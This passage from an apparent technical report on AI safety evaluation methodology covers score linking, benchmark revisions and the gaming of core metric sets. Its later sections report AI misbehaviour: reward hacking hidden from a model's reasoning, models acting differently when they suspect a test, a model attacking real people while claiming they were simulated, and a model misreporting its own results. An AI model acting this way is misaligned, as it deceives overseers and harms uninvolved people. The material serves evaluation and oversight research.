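### Moving a threshold

The H1 threshold of 90 corresponds to 76 on N. The standard error at that point is 1.5 points on H1's scale, or three on N's. An evaluator who wants to be fairly sure that the new rule is no weaker than the old one could require 82 on N, which is two standard errors above 76.

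A link also carries over faults in the old scores. Suppose that after the evaluator set the threshold of 90, H1's items leaked and raised all six models' scores by five points. With clean scores, the equivalent threshold on N would have been 86. Linking through the inflated scores lowers it to 76, which could let unsafe models pass. If items leak, the evaluator should link the tests using only models trained before the leak.

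For severe harms, the evaluator should set the new threshold by asking again what failure rate is tolerable, and use the link between old and new scores only as a check. While both tests are in use, a model should have to pass both, unless the old one is faulty.

### When the two tests measure different things

Mean-sigma linking doesn't use the correlation between the tests, so it produces a tidy formula for any pair, including refusal and truthfulness. The correlation shows whether the formula is any use. The typical gap between a linked score and the real old score is

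SD of the old test × √(2 × (1 − r)).

If the old and new tests have a correlation of 0.95, the gap is about a third of a standard deviation. At 0.5, it is a full standard deviation, which is no better than giving every model the old average. At 0, it is 1.4 standard deviations, which is worse than ignoring the new test.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' factors show how easily a link could fail for safety metrics. A link between tests of refusal strictness and truthfulness would be useless, because the two are almost unrelated. Strictness and contextual harm have a correlation of 0.65, so a model's scores on tests of the two would still typically differ by 0.84 standard deviations after linking, even though both tests' descriptions might mention "harmful requests".

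Even when the correlation is high, models from one developer may fall mostly above the line and those from another mostly below it, in which case the link favours one of them. The evaluator should fit the line separately for each developer that has enough models, and publish N as a new series if the lines clearly differ.

### Linking through shared items

If N includes some of H1's items, the evaluator can link the tests even when no model took both. In item response theory, each calibration usually sets the average trait level of its own models to 0. Suppose 20 shared items have an average difficulty of 0.5 when calibrated on older models and −0.3 when calibrated on newer ones. Because the items are the same, the newer models must be 0.8 stricter on average. Adding 0.8 to the newer models' trait estimates puts those estimates on the old scale.

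If the difficulties also differ in spread, the evaluator can use the mean-sigma formula with the shared items' difficulties in place of the models' scores. Educational testers use this version. Comparing difficulties also helps the evaluator find damaged items. If 19 items became easier by about 0.8 and one by 2.5, the last has probably leaked, and the evaluator should leave it out of the link.

The research group Epoch AI links whole benchmarks in a similar way. Its Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), measures capability, not safety. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the item response formula, but with a difficulty and a slope (equivalent to discrimination) for each benchmark instead of each item. Models tested on several benchmarks provide the overlap, so an old benchmark and a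 new one can be linked through intermediate benchmarks. The index includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

Epoch fixes the scale of its index by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models have no error bars, and every other model's error bars describe its position relative to them. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that all the data are fitted together, so a model's score can shift slightly when Epoch adds results for other models. An evaluator who set a safety threshold on such an index would have to freeze a dated version, because otherwise a model could cross the threshold without anyone retesting it.

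Sparse overlap between datasets limits the method. Anthropic built its own version using about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, that version's scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones because the internal and external data overlap too little.

Scores near 100% cause another problem. Epoch recently adopted a Bayesian version of its model to get better-justified error bars (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, points out that the model can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch lowers it to 99.9%. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, the formula puts a score of 99.9% about 11 index points above one of 99%, more than half the distance between the two anchor models. The effect is smaller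 for a model with scores on many other benchmarks, but safety results are often close to 100%, so a safety index could depend heavily on the value used in place of 100%.

Epoch AI justifies its single scale by the agreement between capability benchmarks, whose median rank correlation is 0.73. That justification wouldn't hold for a single safety index, because safety benchmarks agree much less and some correlate negatively. Epoch's formula allows only positive slopes, so it couldn't fit OR-Bench-Hard alongside the refusal tests. An evaluator should link safety tests only if they measure the same factor.

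### How far METR's old results moved

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has documented a revision of its time horizon measure in unusual detail. The time horizon measures capability as the length of task, in human working time, at which a model has an estimated 50% chance of success. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15. It also updated 53 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31.

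METR rescored 14 of the 33 models and listed their old and new estimates side by side. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed major changes to the testing setup, and some had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend.

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| **GPT-5** | 138 | 214 | +55% |
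| **o3** | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| **Claude Opus 4** | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| **Claude Sonnet 3.7** | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| **GPT-4 1106** | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| **GPT-4 0314** | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

The revision stretched the scale by lowering the estimated horizons of weaker models and raising those of stronger ones. For models since 2023, the horizon's doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131. Mean-sigma linking on the logarithms of the seven pairs gives a slope of about 1.27, which accounts for nearly all of the drop, since 165 ÷ 1.27 is 130 days. Progress looks faster mainly because the new tasks put the same models further apart. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and considers the better suite worth the change.

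To calculate the trend since 2019, METR combined its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with its new estimates for later models and got the same doubling time as before, about 196 days. This is weak evidence that the revision was harmless. The estimates for both GPT-4 versions fell by more than a third, and those for the three earlier models might also have fallen if METR had rescored them, which would have made the trend steeper.

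METR changed its testing software at the same time as its tasks. It ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software to separate the software's effect on scores from the effect of the new tasks. Two of the models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software. On the new tasks, the three models that METR compared had nearly the same horizons with either version.

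Results can also change when the tests stay the same. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that fixing a mistake in its statistical model had lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models.

Such changes often affect trends less than individual scores. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis treats the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the doubling time, but it can change which models fall under a rule with a fixed threshold, such as a horizon above eight hours.

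Longer tasks may not extend the old scale evenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's November 2026 update also added more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. If the open-ended tasks measure a partly different trait, linking scores on the new suite to scores on the old one will be less reliable.

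Safety evaluators could publish a comparison table like METR's. In Anthropic's system cards, for example, it would show how much each older model's figures had changed since the previous card.

### Composite scores

A composite score combines several metrics into one number, so changing one component can reverse a ranking. Suppose a composite averages a refusal test and O, the test of answering harmless requests. Model B scores 95 on O, and model F scores 75.

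| Composite | Model B | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| **Average of H1 and O** | 85.5 | 83.5 |
| **Average of N and O** | 69.5 | 78.5 |
| **Average of linked N and O** | 84.5 | 84.0 |

Replacing H1 with N puts F ahead of B overall, although both tests rank F above B on refusal and the nominal weights are still equal. Scores on N are spread twice as widely as scores on H1, so differences in refusal now count for about twice as much. Linking N to H1's scale before combining the scores restores the original order, but by a small margin.

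Adding or removing a component has a more obvious effect. Adding H2 to H1 and O raises refusal's share of the average from half to two thirds. If each model scores the same on H2 as on H1, F then leads by four points.

Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index, a composite of capability tests, in October 2026. Version 5 added two benchmarks, upgraded three and removed three. The best open-weight model was three points behind the leader in version 4.3 and 12 points behind in version 5.

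Part of that change comes from the new version spreading scores further apart. The gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings grew from 10 points to 20, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's grew from 20 to 29. The same increase in spread would turn a three-point gap into one of about four to six points. The rest of the change probably comes from what the new tests measure, or from models released between versions. The open-weight models were furthest behind on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, both new to the index in this version. Readers can see this only because the company also publishes component scores.

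An evaluator who uses a composite should always report its components. During the overlap, the evaluator should publish both the old and new composites for every model. The two should appear as separate lines on a chart unless the evaluator has linked them.

It may also help to track the long-term trend separately from the current score. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) said it had held back updates to keep its index stable, but that rapid progress now required an interim revision. It dropped GPQA Diamond because the benchmark was saturated. With version 5, the company launched a separate Progress Index to track capability on one continuous scale, so the main index can change without interrupting the trend.

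### What to record at each revision

Readers can check a revision only if the evaluator publishes what changed and why. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is a good example. It offers both versions of the estimates, links to the data and code, and keeps a dated list of updates, including a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. But the entry for the March 2026 correction omits how far the results moved. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* keeps removed tests in a section on legacy evaluations, which helps readers interpret old scores.

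For the swap from H1 to N, a complete record could look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| **Version and date** | Core set 2.0, from 1 March 2027; H1 continues until 1 March 2028 |
| **Change** | N replaces H1; the prompts and scorer stay the same |
| **Reason** | The five best models tied on H1 at two checks in a row |
| **Rejected alternatives** | H2, because it is also close to its ceiling; adding N beside H1, because the two correlate at 0.94 |
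| **Bridge data** | Both scores for models A to F, with exact model versions and test dates |
| **Link** | 82 + 0.5 × (N − 60); typical difference of 2.8 points; not valid for scores on N well above 82 |
| **Effect on decisions** | The release threshold moves from 90 on H1 to 82 on N; model F still passes |

Publishing the scores from rejected alternatives matters most when a developer evaluates its own models. If three refusal tests could have replaced H1, the developer might pick the one on which its models do best. Readers can check for that if all three sets of scores are published. The evaluator should also keep the models' individual answers, not just the totals, because a future revision may need to rescore them after the models are no longer available.

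## What happens when developers optimise for a small set

A core set is useful only while its metrics predict the ones outside it. Those predictions rest on correlations between metrics in earlier models, whose developers had no core set to aim for. Once an evaluator publishes a core set, developers have a reason to raise those scores in particular, and the old correlations may no longer hold.

### A proxy that stops working

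Suppose the core set contains the refusal test H1 and omits its near-copy H2. Across past models, both tests average 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and they correlate at 0.9. The best straight-line prediction is

predicted H2 = 60 + 0.9 × (H1 − 60),

with a typical error of 10 × √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 4.4 points.

A developer's model scores 60 on both tests. After further training on harmful requests worded like those in H1, it scores 75 on H1 and still 60 on H2. The formula predicts 73.5 for H2, which is 13.5 points too high. An overestimate that large would occur for about one in 1,000 models like the earlier ones.

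The table shows what happens if every developer does something similar and H2 never moves.

| Gain on H1 | Correlation of H1 and H2 | Average overestimate of H2 | R² of the old formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.90 | 0 | 0.81 |
| **15 points for every model** | 0.90 | 13.5 | −1.01 |
| **Spread evenly from 0 to 20 points** | 0.78 | 9 | −0.27 |

When every model gains the same amount, the correlation stays at 0.90 even though the predictions have become worse than useless. An evaluator who rechecks only the correlation would miss this, so the check should also compare the average predicted score with the average real score.

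The proxy fails because training can raise H1 without changing what made H1 and H2 correlate. Both scores reflect a model's general tendency to refuse harmful requests, and past models differed mainly in that tendency. Training can strengthen the tendency, which raises both scores, or teach the model to recognise H1's wording, which raises only H1. Past scores don't show which of these a new training method will do. A developer can find out by running H2 before and after training and dividing the gain on H2 by the gain on H1. The old formula implies a ratio of 0.9, but in the example it is 0.

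Metrics outside the set can also get worse. Ren and colleagues quote an argument that a system optimising only some of the variables that matter "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". They list it among intuitive arguments they consider unreliable. Commercial pressure also limits how far most behaviour can drift, because customers would complain. But customers rarely see whether a model deceives its developer or would help with a weapon, so the risk is more worrying for safety metrics than for most others.

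Over-refusal is the most predictable side effect of optimising for a small set. If scores on O vary as widely as those on H1, a correlation of −0.7 suggests that a developer who made the model refuse more of everything, and so raised H1 by 15 points, would lose about 10 points on O.

### Gains from picking the best version

A developer can overfit to a test without training on anything like it. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a model, each of which would refuse 95% of requests like those in H1. On a 300-item test, each version's score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores should be about 97% by chance, so that version's failure rate will look like 3% instead of 5%. The developer can then release that version and report its score without misstating any number.

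On fresh items, the average score would return to 95%. Scores on metrics outside the core set are not inflated in this way, because the developer didn't use them to pick the version. Comparing the two kinds of score can therefore reveal overfitting, but only if somebody still runs the metrics outside the set.

### The Gemini 4 training run

Google has published a real case in which a measure improved while the behaviour behind it got worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run with a penalty for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how training scores its work instead of doing the task. The penalty accidentally reached the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer.

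Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that, over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

An evaluator who measured hacking by searching the reasoning for such words would have reported a large improvement. But if the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the features in the solutions, the number left unmentioned in the reasoning roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

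A comparison run supports the view that the penalty caused the change. According to the report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a similar run after Google hid the reasoning. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, and the penalty acted directly on the text that the measure uses. Training towards a published benchmark is usually less direct, so its effects may be smaller. But nobody at Google was trying to game a metric, which suggests that a proxy can fail without bad intent.

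The second measure was useful because it was based on the solutions. A second word list would not have helped, because it would have been applied to the same reasoning as the first.

### Whether a large suite is harder to game

Supporters of large suites argue that a developer can train for five metrics more easily than for 40. Critics reply that many of the 40 are so similar that one round of training raises their scores together, so the extra tests add little protection.

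The worked example shows why the critics are only partly right. H2 looked redundant on past models, but its results showed that the gain on H1 was narrow. Even if scores on one test predicted scores on another among past models, gaming the first test may not raise scores on the second.

H2 would lose that advantage if it were public too, because the developer could add requests worded like H2's to the training data. Near-copies can also share a weakness. For example, AdvBench and Health-ORSC both score answers by matching set phrases, so a model that learned to open with a stock apology and then help anyway could do well on both.

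Large suites can increase the reward for gaming if the evaluator averages the scores. Five of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' eight benchmarks are refusal tests, so training that raised each of those five scores by 15 points and changed nothing else would raise the average by 9.4 points. In a set of four metrics with only one refusal test, the same training would raise the average by 3.75 points. Large suites also leave more room for selective reporting than a fixed core set does.

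The number of tests is therefore a poor guide to how hard a suite is to game. In Smola's capability data, eight patterns account for 90% of the variation among 114 benchmarks, so even a suite of that size contains far fewer than 114 separate obstacles. Supporters of large suites are right that a developer can neglect any harm that nobody tests. The answer is to publish one metric for each important trait and keep running the rest of the suite privately. A near-copy such as H2 gives more protection as a private check on H1 than as a second public refusal score.

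### Models that suspect a test

A model may also add to the problem by behaving differently when it recognises a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can consider whether it is being tested without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure of this awareness from Anthropic's own audits. An investigator looked inside the model for signs that it was treating the situation as a test, and a second model judged whether those signs were connected to a real choice. It found a connection in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos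 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't adjust the safety scores to account for the awareness.

Two other experiments did measure an effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a shortcut built in as a trap. In some runs, peralice added one line telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but reduced the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

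Fable 5.2 also did well on a wider set of traps, cheating about a third as often as the next-best model, Opus 5.5. But it exploited accidental scoring flaws in an ordinary programming task, and peralice's impression was that it lies and exploits weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5. This work is tentative and was done in a couple of days, and the 34% and 7% come from a single task. If the pattern holds more widely, a core set that measures cheating with traps could show a threefold improvement that users don't experience.

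Evaluations can also make models look less safe than they are in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how models handled the same kind of decision in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in real use. During a long task, an agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to respond safely. All six models in the study did worse in the evaluations than in comparable real situations. The gaps were largest for the models that most often misstated the evaluation's purpose.

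Telling the agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the correct objective improved their results substantially, and naming a wrong one made their results worse. This may explain why a single line had such a large effect on Fable 5.2, because the line mentioned behaviour, which is a clue to what the test was measuring.

A published core set probably makes the objective easier to guess, because its descriptions can end up in training data. A large suite has the same weakness if its tests are public. Adding more tests can narrow the error bars without correcting the error, because a model that recognises 40 traps can behave well in all of them.

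Models' awareness of being tested also affects trends in safety scores. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of US models within months. If their failure rates fell over the same months, readers couldn't tell from the scores alone how much of the fall came from safer behaviour.

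A core set of metrics should count a failure in full even when the model considered the test unreal. In July 2026, during one of AISI's own tests of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets people through software they rely on, against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

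### Looking for suspicious answer patterns

Item response theory offers a partial check because it can identify unlikely patterns of answers, even when the overall score looks normal. For example, a model might refuse difficult requests but comply with easy ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether such patterns reveal a model that changes its behaviour for an evaluation. They told each model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models received this instruction for every item, some only for their weakest category of harm, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared.

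The check flagged at least 80% of the models that were cautious on only some items, using a cutoff that also flags 10% of ordinary models. If two models out of 40 changed their behaviour selectively, the evaluator would expect to flag one or two of them, along with about four ordinary models. A flag is therefore a reason to test a model again with different items, not proof that it behaved differently on purpose.

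A model that is more cautious on every item looks like a stricter model, so catching it requires an earlier estimate of how strict it was. The researchers told the models how to behave, and describe the cases they detected as naive. A model that learned to adjust its answers more evenly could be harder to catch.

### Private metrics as a check on public ones

One safeguard is a private metric that nobody uses for training or for choosing the core set. In the worked example, the evaluator could keep H2 private and run it on each new release. If H1 rises by 15 points and the old relationship still holds, H2 should rise by about 13.5. With 300 items, the change in H2 has a standard error of about four points, small enough to distinguish a rise of 13.5 from no rise.

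Smaller gains are much harder to check. If H1 rises by three points, H2 should rise by 2.7, and it would take almost 6,000 items for that 2.7-point rise to equal three standard errors. Private metrics are therefore most useful for detecting large gains that don't carry over.

A second test also takes work to write, validate and maintain, and outsiders can't inspect it while it stays secret. If the model runs only on its developer's servers, every test run sends the test items to the developer. An independent evaluator can ask the developer to agree not to store them, but has to trust the developer to keep that agreement.

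Frequent feedback would turn the private metric into another target, just as held-out models become less useful with reuse. The evaluator should therefore give developers one result per release, after the model is final. A metric kept in reserve to replace a leaked one can serve as the private check until it is needed, but once it joins the public set, the evaluator needs a new private metric.

### Full runs to re-estimate the proxies

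The evaluator should also run the whole suite occasionally, including the metrics that the core set is supposed to predict. The most important models to test are those trained after the core set became public. Pooling their results with those of older models can hide the fact that a core metric no longer predicts the others. If two tests correlate at 0.9 across 100 old models and 0.4 across 20 new ones, the pooled correlation is about 0.82, assuming each test has the same mean and spread in both groups.

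Twenty new models are enough to detect a large drop in correlation but not a small one, because the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.9 would run from about 0.76 to 0.96. The evaluator should choose the models, because a developer could leave out the ones on which the proxies fail.

Most of the cost comes from agent tests. At the $500 per model per test mentioned earlier, running ten agent tests on 20 models would cost $100,000, while question-and-answer tests add only a few dollars per model. Running the tests yearly fits the review schedule suggested for the core set. An evaluator who can't afford that could run the question-and-answer tests in full every year and a random half of the tasks in each agent test. If a proxy fails, the evaluator should stop claiming that the core set covers the omitted metric and report that metric directly until a better proxy is available.

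### New items for the same test

Evaluators can protect a test against memorised answers by replacing its items while keeping its specification fixed. The specification describes the harm, the kinds of request, their intended difficulty and the scoring rule. For each round, evaluators write new items that fit the specification and compare scores on the old and new items.

Detecting a small difference takes many items. For the version that appeared to fail 3% of the time but really failed 5%, an evaluator would need about 1,500 items in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Newly written items may also be harder or easier than intended, so the evaluator needs to include some unpublished items in both rounds to link the scores.

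A developer can train on the published description of a harm, and if the model then refuses such requests in any wording, that is a real improvement. But a model may still easily recognise new items as a test if they follow a familiar format, so some items should come from real use, with private details removed.

### Searching for failures that no metric names

The remaining safeguard is open-ended testing, in which people or AI agents look for bad behaviour without a fixed list of questions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests for known risks with monitoring during training and internal use, deployment simulations, and adversarial auditing designed to provoke failures.

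A fixed metric doesn't measure behaviour that nobody thought to test for. Cheng's example is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is better than any later model at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, an ability that could help a model hide its intentions from a monitor. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet. AISI's incident is similar, since a score for completing hacking tasks would not count an attack on uninvolved people as a failure.

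Reading individual transcripts can also correct the metrics. When peralice first looked at the few runs in which graders had marked Fable 5.2 as cheating, the graders seemed wrong. Closer reading showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

Open-ended testing takes skilled people's time, and its results are hard to compare. If auditors find three failures in one model and five in the next, the second model may be worse, or the auditors may have had more time or become better at looking. Open-ended testing therefore can't replace the core set for tracking trends. It should have its own budget, because it is easy to cut after a year when it finds little and has no score to report. A serious failure that others can reproduce can become a new test under the usual rules for adding one.
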